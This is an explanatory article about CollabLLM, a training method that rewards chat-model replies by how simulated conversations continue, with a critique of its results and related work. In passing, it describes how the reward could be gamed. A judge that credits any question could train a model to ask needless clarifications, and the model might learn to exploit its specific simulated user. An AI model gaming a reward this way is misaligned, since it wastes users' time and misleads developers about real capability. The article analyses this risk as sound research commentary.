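# CollabLLM: training language models to collaborate over a whole conversation

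## Why chat assistants guess instead of asking

CollabLLM is a method for training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to work with a person over a whole conversation. It is used during fine-tuning, when developers adjust how a model replies after it has learned from a large amount of text. Developers usually judge each reply by itself at this stage. CollabLLM instead scores a reply by how well simulated continuations of the conversation turn out, so asking the user a question can score higher than answering immediately.

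The difference matters when a request leaves something out. Wu and Galley (2025), in *Building the Future of Collaborative AI*, introduce the method with a complaint from the technology journalist Casey Newton about Operator, an AI agent that used a web browser for the user. Newton asked it to help him buy groceries on the delivery service Instacart. He expected it to ask where he lived, which shop he used and what he wanted. Instead, it opened Instacart and began looking for milk in shops in Des Moines, Iowa.

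According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. It did not get stuck here, because a search for milk returns results as readily in the wrong city as in the right one.

An assistant with an incomplete request can guess, ask, or produce a draft and wait for corrections. Guessing is best when one reading is obvious. When the guess is wrong, the user has to notice and fix it, which may be too late if an agent has already acted. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) lists irreversible mistakes among the results of acting early on a vague instruction. Asking avoids this but takes the user's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. A draft gives the user something concrete to react to, but the user must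 read it and may have to correct it several times. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi make the choice depend on how much the user values speed over care and whether one interpretation is clearly more likely than the others.

### How training rewards the guess

Developers commonly shape a chat assistant's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that followed written instructions more reliably. People compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each reply a number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher numbers. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement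 Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, write out the standard assumption that links the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,y) - r(c,y')\big)$$

Here $c$ is the context, $y$ and $y'$ are two candidate replies, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a probability. The more the reward for $y$ exceeds the reward for $y'$, the more likely a person is to prefer $y$. The formula includes nothing that happens after the reply, so $r$ is a single-turn reward, which is a training score given to one reply on its own.

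*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the habit of guessing to this kind of reward. A direct answer looks complete when the rater sees it, while the benefit of a question appears only after the user has replied and the assistant has used the reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had already offered this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Shani and colleagues similarly argue that a rater can hardly tell whether asking or answering was better without seeing the user's reaction and the assistant's next message.

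Some measurements support this diagnosis. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 conversations between people, a hundred each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the same conversation history. They then counted "grounding acts", which speakers use to check that they understand each other (requests for clarification, follow-up questions and acknowledgements). The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain one. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. In the other two settings, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification.

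Shaikh and colleagues also concluded that preference training erodes grounding, but their evidence on clarifying questions is thin. They compared versions of the Mistral model with and without preference training on the emotional-support conversations. Follow-up questions made up 16% of messages with the training and 20% without it. Requests for clarification made up 0.9% with it and 0.5% without it, too few to conclude much. A prompt meant to correct the problem overshot, raising GPT-3.5's follow-up questions to 42% of messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters.

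In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that the models they tested could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when given the same sort of question to answer. The models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved documents. These results give reason to doubt that models guess simply because they don't notice ambiguity. We would expect such results if training had rewarded answers over questions, although they don't show that RLHF is the stage responsible.

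### A goal the assistant cannot see

Wu and colleagues describe the situation formally. A user has a goal $g$, which the assistant does not know. The conversation runs for $K$ turns, and in turn $j$ the user writes $u_j$ and the model replies with $m_j$. The model chooses its reply from the history $t^h_j$, which consists of all the earlier turns and the user's latest message. The whole conversation, $t_{1:K}$, then earns a reward

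$$R^*(t_{1:K} \mid g)$$

that reflects both success at the task and the user's experience, including the time it took. Training on single-turn rewards pushes up a different quantity, the sum of the scores for the separate replies:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} R(m_j \mid t^h_j)$$

A high sum does not guarantee a high $R^*$. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user wants an engaging article. A model can score well on the introduction and again on the conclusion even if the two don't fit together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone adds no text to the article but may do more to improve it.

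The goal $g$ is also missing from the sum. Each score depends only on what the user has said so far, and in an underspecified request the user has not said enough. A basket of groceries from Des Moines might be a reasonable response to the words Newton typed, even though it was useless for what Newton wanted.

Asking is not always the right move. A pointless question lowers $R^*$ because $R^*$ counts the user's time. Wu and Galley contrast most practical tasks, where a string of questions without progress is a failure, with the game of 20 Questions, where a premature answer defeats the purpose. The training objective has to let a model distinguish such cases. CollabLLM proposes the multiturn-aware reward, which is the average quality of the simulated conversations that follow a reply.

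Ten researchers wrote the paper: five at Stanford, including first author Shirley Wu, four at Microsoft and one at Georgia Tech. They published it in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. ICML named it one of that year's six Outstanding Papers.

### Earlier attempts to look past the next reply

Before CollabLLM, several groups had trained models on the consequences of a reply. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) taught Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to ask about a user's preferences before carrying out everyday requests. A second model played a user with an invented persona, and GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal answer. They simulated ten conversations for each pairing of task and persona, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and fine-tuned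 the questioner on it. After two rounds, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone damaged the model's ability to answer, so they added its own answers to the training data. The training objective did not account for the user's time.

Zhang, Knox and Choi came closest to CollabLLM. They worked with factual questions that have several correct answers depending on what the asker means, and simulated one user for each answer. A clarifying question earned the share of those users who, after replying to it, received the answer they expected:

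$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of users, $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer the model finally gives that user, and EM is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if not. Suppose two users ask the same question about football but mean different sports, and the answer depends on the sport. A direct reply can match only one user's expected answer, so it scores at most 1/2. A clarifying question that separates the two readings can score 1. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

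Zhang and colleagues trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on the resulting rankings using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. They scored the models by F1, which measures the overlap between the answers given and the answers expected, here out of 100. Llama 2 scored 32.8, Llama 3 scored 36.5 and Gemma scored 33.9, compared with 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when an existing single-turn reward model ranked the same candidate questions. These versions always asked a question. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored only 24.3, which suggests that knowing when to ask was harder than asking well.

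Some of the gain may come from hints, because the simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without naming it. On questions with a single correct answer, where there should be little to clarify, Llama 2's score rose from about 25 when it answered directly to 38 when it asked a question first. Zhang and colleagues also limited their study to one question followed by one answer, and left longer conversations to future work. CollabLLM studies longer conversations in writing, coding and mathematics, though Wu and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper.

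Shani and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied the comparison to entire conversations. They trained small T5 models, the larger with three billion parameters, to teach a simulated student, using labels that marked which of two complete lessons was better. Google's Gemini Ultra then compared lessons from two versions of the larger model, and 82% of the time it rated the version trained with conversation-level RLHF better than the one trained with single-turn RLHF. Wu and colleagues distinguish their method from this line of work by saying that the earlier methods learn from rewards assigned to finished conversations. That description is loose, because Shani and colleagues' algorithm generates new conversations with the current model and estimates how much each turn contributed.

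One baseline in that study compared two candidate replies by continuing the conversation from each and judging the endings, which is close to CollabLLM's approach. A model trained on these judgments with RLHF won only 48.5% of comparisons against one trained with a judge that read the two replies and estimated their effect on the conversation. Shani and colleagues suggest that judgments based on continued conversations become biased as the model changes during training. Some variants of CollabLLM guard against this by running new simulations with the model as it learns.

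### Why the problem has outlasted these models

The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors can work alone for much longer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) argues that AI companies often treat autonomous work as a model's most important capability, and so do not optimise models and interfaces for people who stay involved. It also argues that in most real work, users cannot specify everything at the start and walk away. It quotes a frontier developer's documentation, which reports that "the benefits of the model were less clear" in interactive, hands-on use than in long autonomous runs.

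Thinking Machines has a product to promote, a model that takes in speech, video and text continuously and can respond while the user is still talking. Its remedy changes the interface, while CollabLLM keeps turn-by-turn chat and changes the reward. But the complaint applies regardless of the remedy, because an agent that misreads a request and then works unsupervised has more time to build on the mistake.

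Recent models sometimes ask too much and sometimes too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with details removed. Among trials where a model asked at least one question, a judge model flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% and Google's Gemini models for clarifying too little in 31%. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a human or simulated operator held facts that the request left out. The models' first plans were unworkable on 5 to 28% of tasks when they had every fact at the start, and on 58 to 98% when facts were missing. The models could ask the operator for the missing facts, but they uncovered those that would change the best plan only 39 to 52% of the time. They uncovered similarly worded facts that didn't affect the best plan almost as often, 32 to 41% of the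 time.

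## How CollabLLM scores a reply by the conversation that follows

To compute a reply's multiturn-aware reward (MR), CollabLLM has the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation from that reply several times, and averages the grades. Wu and colleagues define MR as

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t^h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j \sim P(t^f_j \mid t_{1:j})}\, R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g)$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply $m_j$, $t^f_j$ is the part that follows, $P$ is the distribution of possible continuations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those continuations. $R^*$ is still the value of a whole conversation to a user with goal $g$, but MR assigns that value to a single reply, so ordinary training algorithms can use it.

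### The three parts of the grade

No program can measure $R^*$ directly, because it includes the user's experience. Wu and colleagues approximate it as

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\mathrm{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term measures task success. $\mathrm{Extract}(t)$ extracts the final answer from the conversation, and $S$ compares it with a reference solution $y_g$. For code, $S$ records whether the program passes the problem's tests. For mathematics, an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies or conversations against written criteria) checks the answer against the known solution. For documents, $S$ is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, here a published article.

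The second term penalizes length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The penalty is $\lambda$ per token, up to a maximum of 1. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. For documents, which vary more in length, they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.0001, which moves that point to 10,000 tokens. Text beyond that point adds no penalty, which may matter in mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B, the model they fine-tuned, averaged 3,400 tokens per conversation before training.

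The last term is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as interactivity, meaning how well the assistant engages with the user and asks relevant questions. The interactivity prompt describes three grades, the highest for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and the lowest for one that asks few. None of the descriptions mentions unnecessary questions, although the judge has the information to recognise them because it sees the full problem and the correct answer.

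### The simulated user

Having real people answer every trial reply would be too slow and expensive, so Wu and colleagues use a user simulator, a language model that is given the user's goal and plays the user. They chose GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the writing task, its prompt contains the conversation so far, a description of what the user wants and a finished document that would satisfy the user. The prompt also includes an instruction not to copy from the description or the document.

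The simulator is prompted to play a somewhat lazy and fallible user. Early on, the user should make vague or incomplete demands, such as asking for an essay on climate change without giving its length or period. The user should sometimes misspell words, get dates wrong or ask unclear questions, and may fail to notice the assistant's errors. Before each message, the simulator writes down the assistant's current solution and its own private reasoning, which can include how far the draft falls short of the goal document. It ends the conversation when it judges that the user has what they wanted or that the assistant can't help further.

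Two of these instructions favour asking questions. One has the simulator open with a vague request, which leaves the assistant something to ask about, and the other has it provide the necessary information when the assistant asks for details. A model trained with this simulated user therefore gets plenty of practice with incomplete requests and probably much less with requests it should simply carry out.

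Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues set a window size, $w$, the maximum number of future turns they simulate when scoring a reply. A turn is one user message and one assistant reply. They use $w = 2$, which is enough for the user to answer a question, the assistant to write some code, the user to object and the assistant to fix the code. They simulate three futures for each reply, so scoring one reply can take six user messages and six further assistant replies.

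Three simulated futures give only a rough estimate of a reply's value. If two replies each led to working code half the time, their pass rates over three futures would still differ in 69% of comparisons. Training can still work despite this noise because it averages over thousands of turns, but a single MR score is weak evidence about a reply.

### From GPT-4o's conversations to a trained model

Training began with conversations in which GPT-4o, rather than Llama, played the assistant and produced several replies at each point. Wu and colleagues ranked these replies by MR and labelled the higher-ranked ones "chosen" and the lower-ranked ones "rejected". They then added the chosen reply and the first simulated turn after it to the conversation, and repeated the process until the conversation ended. This gave them 500 training conversations for each kind of task, averaging about five turns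 each. For code, chosen replies had a mean MR of 0.49, compared with 0.21 for rejected ones. The means were 0.86 and 0.55 for mathematics, and 0.31 and 0.25 for documents.

CollabLLM used this data for supervised fine-tuning, which trained Llama to reproduce the chosen replies, and for offline DPO, which trained it to make each chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Both used LoRA, a technique that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which takes much less memory.

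In the later online stages, Llama itself wrote the replies and took part in the simulations. Online DPO started from the offline DPO model and built new pairs of chosen and rejected replies as the model changed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) started from the supervised model. PPO makes a reply more likely if it scores better than expected and less likely if it scores worse, and limits how much each update can change the model.

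Changing the assistant changes what MR measures. In the offline data, a question's score depends on how well GPT-4o used the user's answer, but Llama, with eight billion parameters, may not use the same answer as well. In online training, the score depends on how well Llama itself uses the answer.

There is independent evidence that training on a model's own conversations helps. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, trained another eight-billion-parameter Llama with REFUEL, a method that also compares replies by simulating how the conversation continues after each one. Averaged over five turns, GPT-4 preferred REFUEL's replies to the original model's 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for a similar method that started its simulations from conversations in an existing dataset. REFUEL was behind that method on the first turn and ahead on the other four.

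Simulation is the computationally demanding part of this method. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, estimate that scoring intermediate steps through simulated continuations takes eight to ten times more samples. Their method grades only finished conversations and trains a second model to divide each grade among the turns. Although MR requires simulation, it does not need human ratings or a separately trained reward model.

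Wu and colleagues released code for building the datasets and for all the training stages. Separate CollabLLM models for writing, code and mathematics are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A later version of the training code, verl's *Recipe* (2025), is part of an open-source reinforcement learning library. It replaces PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each reply against the average for other replies to the same prompt. Its mathematics example sets a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the paper's rate, so running it unchanged discourages long replies less.

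### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a function that cleans up a list of names but doesn't say whether to remove duplicates. The assistant can write the code at once or ask about duplicates. All the numbers below are invented. $\lambda$ is 0.0005, and each reply has three simulated futures.

If the assistant writes code immediately, the final program passes its tests in one of three simulated conversations. These conversations average 1,200 tokens because the user has to explain what went wrong and the assistant has to rewrite the code. The judge scores them 0.4. If the assistant asks a question first, the program passes in two of three conversations, the average length is 800 tokens, and the judge's score is 0.8.

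Suppose the user had mentioned duplicates in the original request. The code then passes every time whether or not the assistant asks a question, so asking only makes the conversation longer. The table includes two judges for this case, a generous one that rewards any question and a strict one that gives no extra credit for a needless question.

| Request | Reply | Task success | Length charge | Judge | MR |
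|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Code at once | 0.33 | 0.6 (1,200 tokens) | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Ambiguous | Question first | 0.67 | 0.4 (800 tokens) | 0.8 | 1.07 |
| Clear | Code at once | 1 | 0.2 (400 tokens) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Clear | Needless question, generous judge | 1 | 0.3 (600 tokens) | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Clear | Needless question, strict judge | 1 | 0.3 (600 tokens) | 0.4 | 1.1 |

For the ambiguous request, asking a question earns a much higher reward than writing code immediately. When the request is clear, the needless question adds 200 tokens, which lowers its reward by 0.1, but it still earns more than the immediate code if the judge scores it more than 0.1 higher. The judge therefore has to distinguish useful questions from needless ones, or MR will train the model to ask even when the request is clear.

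The other two terms rank all these replies correctly without the judge's score. For the ambiguous request, code scores −0.27 and the question scores 0.27. For the clear request, code scores 0.8 and the question scores 0.7. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant on a reward of this kind, task performance minus a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) instead adds a bonus for the information a question draws out. A question that makes no progress gets the average look-ahead value at that point in the conversation, minus a penalty.

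Dropping the judge would also have drawbacks. Tests can show whether code works, but BLEU is a crude measure of an article, and neither measures whether the conversation was pleasant or helped the user think.

### The reward on a real request

Wu and colleagues illustrate MR with an ambiguous coding request. The simulated user wanted a Python function that used the language-processing library NLTK to tokenise a text file (split it into words). The unmodified Llama immediately wrote a function that also converted the text to lower case, removed the punctuation and dropped common words such as "the", none of which the user had asked for. The user later corrected these choices, but the final code still failed.

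The CollabLLM model asked which version of NLTK the user had, which tokeniser to use and whether to handle errors. It also said it assumed the punctuation should stay, so the user could correct it if necessary. The user didn't know the version, chose the basic tokeniser, wanted simple error handling and agreed about the punctuation. The resulting code passed every test, though the question about the version seems to have contributed nothing. MR scores the reply as a whole, so it can't show which parts earned the score.

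Wu and colleagues then scored the two opening replies with several rewards. An LLM judge rated the guess more helpful, even though the judge's prompt included the user's intent. Task success alone gave both replies zero, because the guess was wrong and the questions contained no code to test. Adding the length penalty and the judge's score, still without simulating any future turns, put the questions slightly ahead. MR put them much further ahead, especially with $w = 2$ or $w = 3$. Wu and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate the method.

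In the broader comparison, which covers only the writing task, Wu and colleagues trained models with six rewards: MR with $w$ at 1, 2 and 3, and three immediate rewards (helpfulness, task success alone, and task success combined with the length penalty and judge's score). The combined reward is MR with $w = 0$, so comparing it with the other MR rewards isolates the effect of simulation. The researchers report that the rewards that used simulation did better than the immediate ones, and that longer windows generally improved performance and efficiency. They chose $w = 2$ to balance these gains against the extra computation.

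Document quality barely differed across the six rewards, with BLEU ranging from about 0.365 to 0.373. On a task built from 100 articles, a gap that small could easily be noise. Conversation length varied more, from roughly 1,840 to 2,190 tokens, and interactivity ranged from about 0.54 to 0.70. The comparison is evidence that looking ahead makes conversations shorter and more interactive, but it gives little reason to think that it produces better documents.

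### Is the reward causal?

Wu and colleagues also claim that MR differs in kind from earlier multi-turn training. They call methods such as those of Shani and colleagues and Gao and colleagues "correlational" because, they say, these teach a model to imitate replies that went along with success. They argue that MR measures a reply's causal effect because the procedure varies the reply and simulates how the conversation would continue in each case.

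MR is what reinforcement learning calls an action value, usually written $Q$. An action value is the total reward expected from taking a given action in a given situation and then continuing with the current policy, the model's way of choosing actions. Here, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. CollabLLM estimates this value by sampling continuations of the conversation and cutting them off after $w$ turns.

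An action value estimated this way can reasonably be called causal. The training procedure sets the reply and leaves everything before it unchanged, so a difference in average outcomes comes from the reply. The effect is measured on a simulated user and applies to real people only to the extent that they respond as the simulated user does. Wu and colleagues also use front-door adjustment, a formula for estimating causal effects from observed data when a hidden factor influences both cause and outcome. The adjustment is unnecessary in a simulation where the experimenter sets the cause, and the equation they derive is an ordinary expected reward.

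REFUEL is causal in the same sense. It picks a turn in a conversation, samples two replies from that point and continues both conversations to the end, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. Gao and colleagues call these continuations "counter-factual trajectories". They show that the difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' action values:

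$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_{H+1}) - r(s'_{H+1})\big] = Q(s_h, y_h) - Q(s_h, y'_h)$$

In this equation, $s_h$ is the conversation at turn $h$, $y_h$ and $y'_h$ are the two replies, and $s_{H+1}$ and $s'_{H+1}$ are the finished conversations. Training adjusts the relative probability of the two replies to match the difference. Zhang and colleagues had also ranked alternative replies to the same request by what simulated users got from them. The claim that earlier methods only learned correlations is wrong about both methods.

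Wu and colleagues have a better case against methods that give every reply in a conversation the same final score. Such a method rewards a pointless question whenever the conversation happens to end well. Comparing alternative replies from the same point avoids this problem, because the conversations are identical up to the reply. But if the current model generates the conversations, the undeserved credit tends to cancel out over enough of them. The main advantage of comparing replies from a shared point is that it takes fewer conversations to identify which replies helped.

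CollabLLM differs from REFUEL more clearly in what it rewards. REFUEL scores conversations with an existing reward model, and its simulated user's next message depends only on the conversation so far. CollabLLM gives its simulated user a goal that the assistant can't see, grades the result against that goal, and lowers the score as the conversation gets longer.

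## What tests with simulated and real users show

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM in three kinds of simulated conversation, on a set of ambiguous questions unlike its training data, and in a writing study with 201 people. It usually did better than the comparison models, but most of the margins were small.

### Documents, code and mathematics

For the simulated tests, Wu and colleagues adapted three existing datasets. In the writing test, the simulated user wants a document close to one of 100 articles from the blogging site Medium. In the coding test, the user needs help with one of 600 programming problems, and the score is the share of final programs that pass their tests. The mathematics test uses 200 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in all three tests.

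The tests compare CollabLLM with two other models. Base is the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B. Proactive Base is the same model with a long prompt that instructs it to ask clarifying questions, suggest next steps and limit how much the user has to read. The main results come from the version of CollabLLM trained with online DPO.

| Task | Measure | Base | Proactive Base | Online DPO | Change from Proactive Base |
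|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | +5.1% |
| Documents | Tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | −8.3% |
| Documents | Interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | +48.4% |
| Code | Programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% | +18.2% |
| Code | Tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 | −13.2% |
| Code | Interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 | +54.3% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | +32.0% |
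| Mathematics | Tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 | −18.3% |
| Mathematics | Interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 | +30.4% |

The abstract reports 18.5% higher task performance, which is the average of three relative gains in task success (5.1%, 18.2% and 32.0%). The absolute gains are 1.8 BLEU points, two percentage points in code and four in mathematics. The relative gain in mathematics is large because the starting score was low. Proactive Base solved 25 of the 200 problems, and the trained model solved 33. The trained model still failed 87% of the coding problems.

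Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. Treating the two models' results as independent gives a standard error of the difference of roughly 3.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Both gains are only slightly larger than one standard error, so each is weak evidence on its own. Scores improved on all three tasks, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. Because the models attempted the same problems, a problem-by-problem comparison might be more sensitive.

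Results for the other training methods were less consistent. PPO produced the best documents (38.5 BLEU) and the best code (14.0% passed), but in mathematics it reached only 13.0%, half a point above Proactive Base. PPO's average relative gain was about 14%. In writing, the prompt alone raised BLEU by 2.8 points, and adding online DPO raised it by less than that. But Wu and colleagues say the prompted model is rigid and sometimes asks questions when nothing needs clarifying.

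The reported 46.3% average gain in interactivity contains a small inconsistency. For documents and code, Wu and colleagues compare online DPO with Proactive Base, the better of the two comparison models. For mathematics, they report a gain of 36.4%, which matches a comparison with Base, which scored 44. Compared with Proactive Base, which scored 46, the gain is 30.4%, and the average across the three tasks falls to about 44%.

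An LLM judge's score for interactivity was part of the training reward, so a higher score mainly confirms that training produced the behaviour it rewarded. GPT-4o-mini also simulated the user in both training and testing. CollabLLM may have learned how to get information out of that model in particular, and these tests can't distinguish that from a general ability to work with people.

Some of the improvement may also have come from imitating a stronger model, because GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies in the initial training conversations. When six rewards were compared on the writing task, even those that ignored the rest of the conversation produced BLEU scores above Proactive Base's 35.0, which gives some reason to suspect this.

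### Knowing when to ask

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model trained on coding would still ask clarifying questions on a different kind of task, without further training. They gave it questions from Abg-CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, with each question labelled as ambiguous or clear. In one passage, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and later goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could be about leaving the zoo or about the grandparents leaving the child.

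The right action is to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and to answer when it is clear. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.84% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.26% for Base. It answered 72.32% of clear questions without asking, compared with 90.40% for Base, so it asked for unnecessary clarification on more than a quarter of them. GPT-4o asked less often than either model, requesting clarification on about 15% of ambiguous questions and 4% of clear ones.

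CollabLLM asked more questions than Base, especially when requests were ambiguous. It asked 25 percentage points more often when a request was ambiguous than when it was clear, while the gap for Base was 7 points. But if asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask when needed, CollabLLM does better than Base only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous. Wu and colleagues weight the two scores equally, as if half of requests were ambiguous, which gives CollabLLM 62.58% and Base 53.33%.

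The test also counts only the choice between asking and answering. A clarifying question earns credit whether or not it addresses the actual ambiguity.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $10 per conversation. The study website assigned each person to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and the person chose a topic from a list. Participants first made notes by answering at least six questions about the topic. They then wrote the document over at least eight exchanges with Base, Proactive Base or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and at the end rated the document and the whole interaction on the same scale.

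According to the abstract, CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. This appears to be the difference in percentage points between the 56.9% of CollabLLM users who rated their document "very good" (a score of 9 or 10) and the 39.3% of Base users who did. The gap is only 2.9 points for ratings of at least "good", which 91.4% of CollabLLM users and 88.5% of Base users gave.

In discussing their results, Wu and colleagues give no confidence interval or significance test for the 17.6-point difference. The percentages they report are consistent with 33 of 58 people choosing "very good" for CollabLLM and 24 of 61 for Base. If those counts are right, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly zero to 35 points.

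On Microsoft's research site, Wu and colleagues compare CollabLLM with the best of the other models on each measure. CollabLLM's average rating on the ten-point scale was 0.12 points higher for document quality and 0.14 points higher for the interaction. People also finished 129 seconds sooner with CollabLLM.

In a similar study, *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers write documents with nine assistants and rate the results from 1 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 8.20 for document quality, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, averaged 8.29. When two people used the same assistant on the same topic, their document ratings differed by more than one point in 42.5% of cases. Such ratings are evidently too coarse to separate most assistants, so a gain of 0.12 could be a real improvement that barely shows on the scale, or it could equally be chance, with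 only about 60 people using each assistant.

Users spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with Base, and 15.6% less than with Proactive Base. CollabLLM's questions evidently didn't slow people down overall, although Proactive Base also asked questions and its users took the longest. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study could not show whether CollabLLM would let people finish in three or four, or whether someone with a satisfactory first draft would have preferred to stop there.

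Ratings during the conversation also favoured the assistants that asked questions. Base's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while those of CollabLLM and Proactive Base rose, with CollabLLM's consistently higher. The written comments suggest why. One person complained that Base "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another said that Proactive Base asked the same questions "over and over". A CollabLLM user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". CollabLLM had a milder problem with repetition, with one user reporting that they had to repeat information. Another found that it didn't know about a recent sporting event.

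The instructions probably helped the assistants that asked questions. Wu and colleagues told participants to share their notes gradually, as they would in an ordinary chat, and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. This kept people from putting everything into a single detailed request, but it also meant that every participant held back information the assistant could ask for. A person who puts everything in the first message would gain less from CollabLLM, and one who ignores questions might find it worse than Base.

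### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user in training matters, which neither the benchmarks nor the study of 201 people shows. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they trained several copies of the same assistant with the same algorithm and judges, and varied only the simulator.

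One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, playing a user according to instructions adapted from CollabLLM's simulator prompt. Suh and colleagues made another by fine-tuning the same model to predict what real users wrote in about 269,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models. Both simulators received a short summary of the user's goal, which the assistant could not see.

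Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through the research platform Prolific for a writing study modelled on CollabLLM's, with the same three kinds of document. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. A win rate of 50% means people had no overall preference.

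| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs the role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People noticed no improvement in the assistant after it was trained with the role-playing simulator. They had a modest but clear preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

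Testing only with the role-playing simulator would have hidden the difference between the two trained assistants. In that test, judges scored them 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, and the untrained assistant 68.5. Suh and colleagues then used a simulator that neither assistant had trained with, fine-tuned on a separate set of real conversations. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 73.0, the other trained assistant 82.8, and the untrained one 61.1. Training with the role-playing simulator had helped, but less than the first test suggested. CollabLLM's benchmark results all come from tests that use the same kind of simulator as training.

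More realistic role-playing closed part of the gap. Suh and colleagues measured this on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and judges check it against a list of criteria. The assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. This rose to 59.9% when simulated conversations opened with a real user's message, and to 61.3% when the simulator also adopted varied personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4%. Using a larger model as the role-player did not improve the win rate significantly, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised it to 75.0%.

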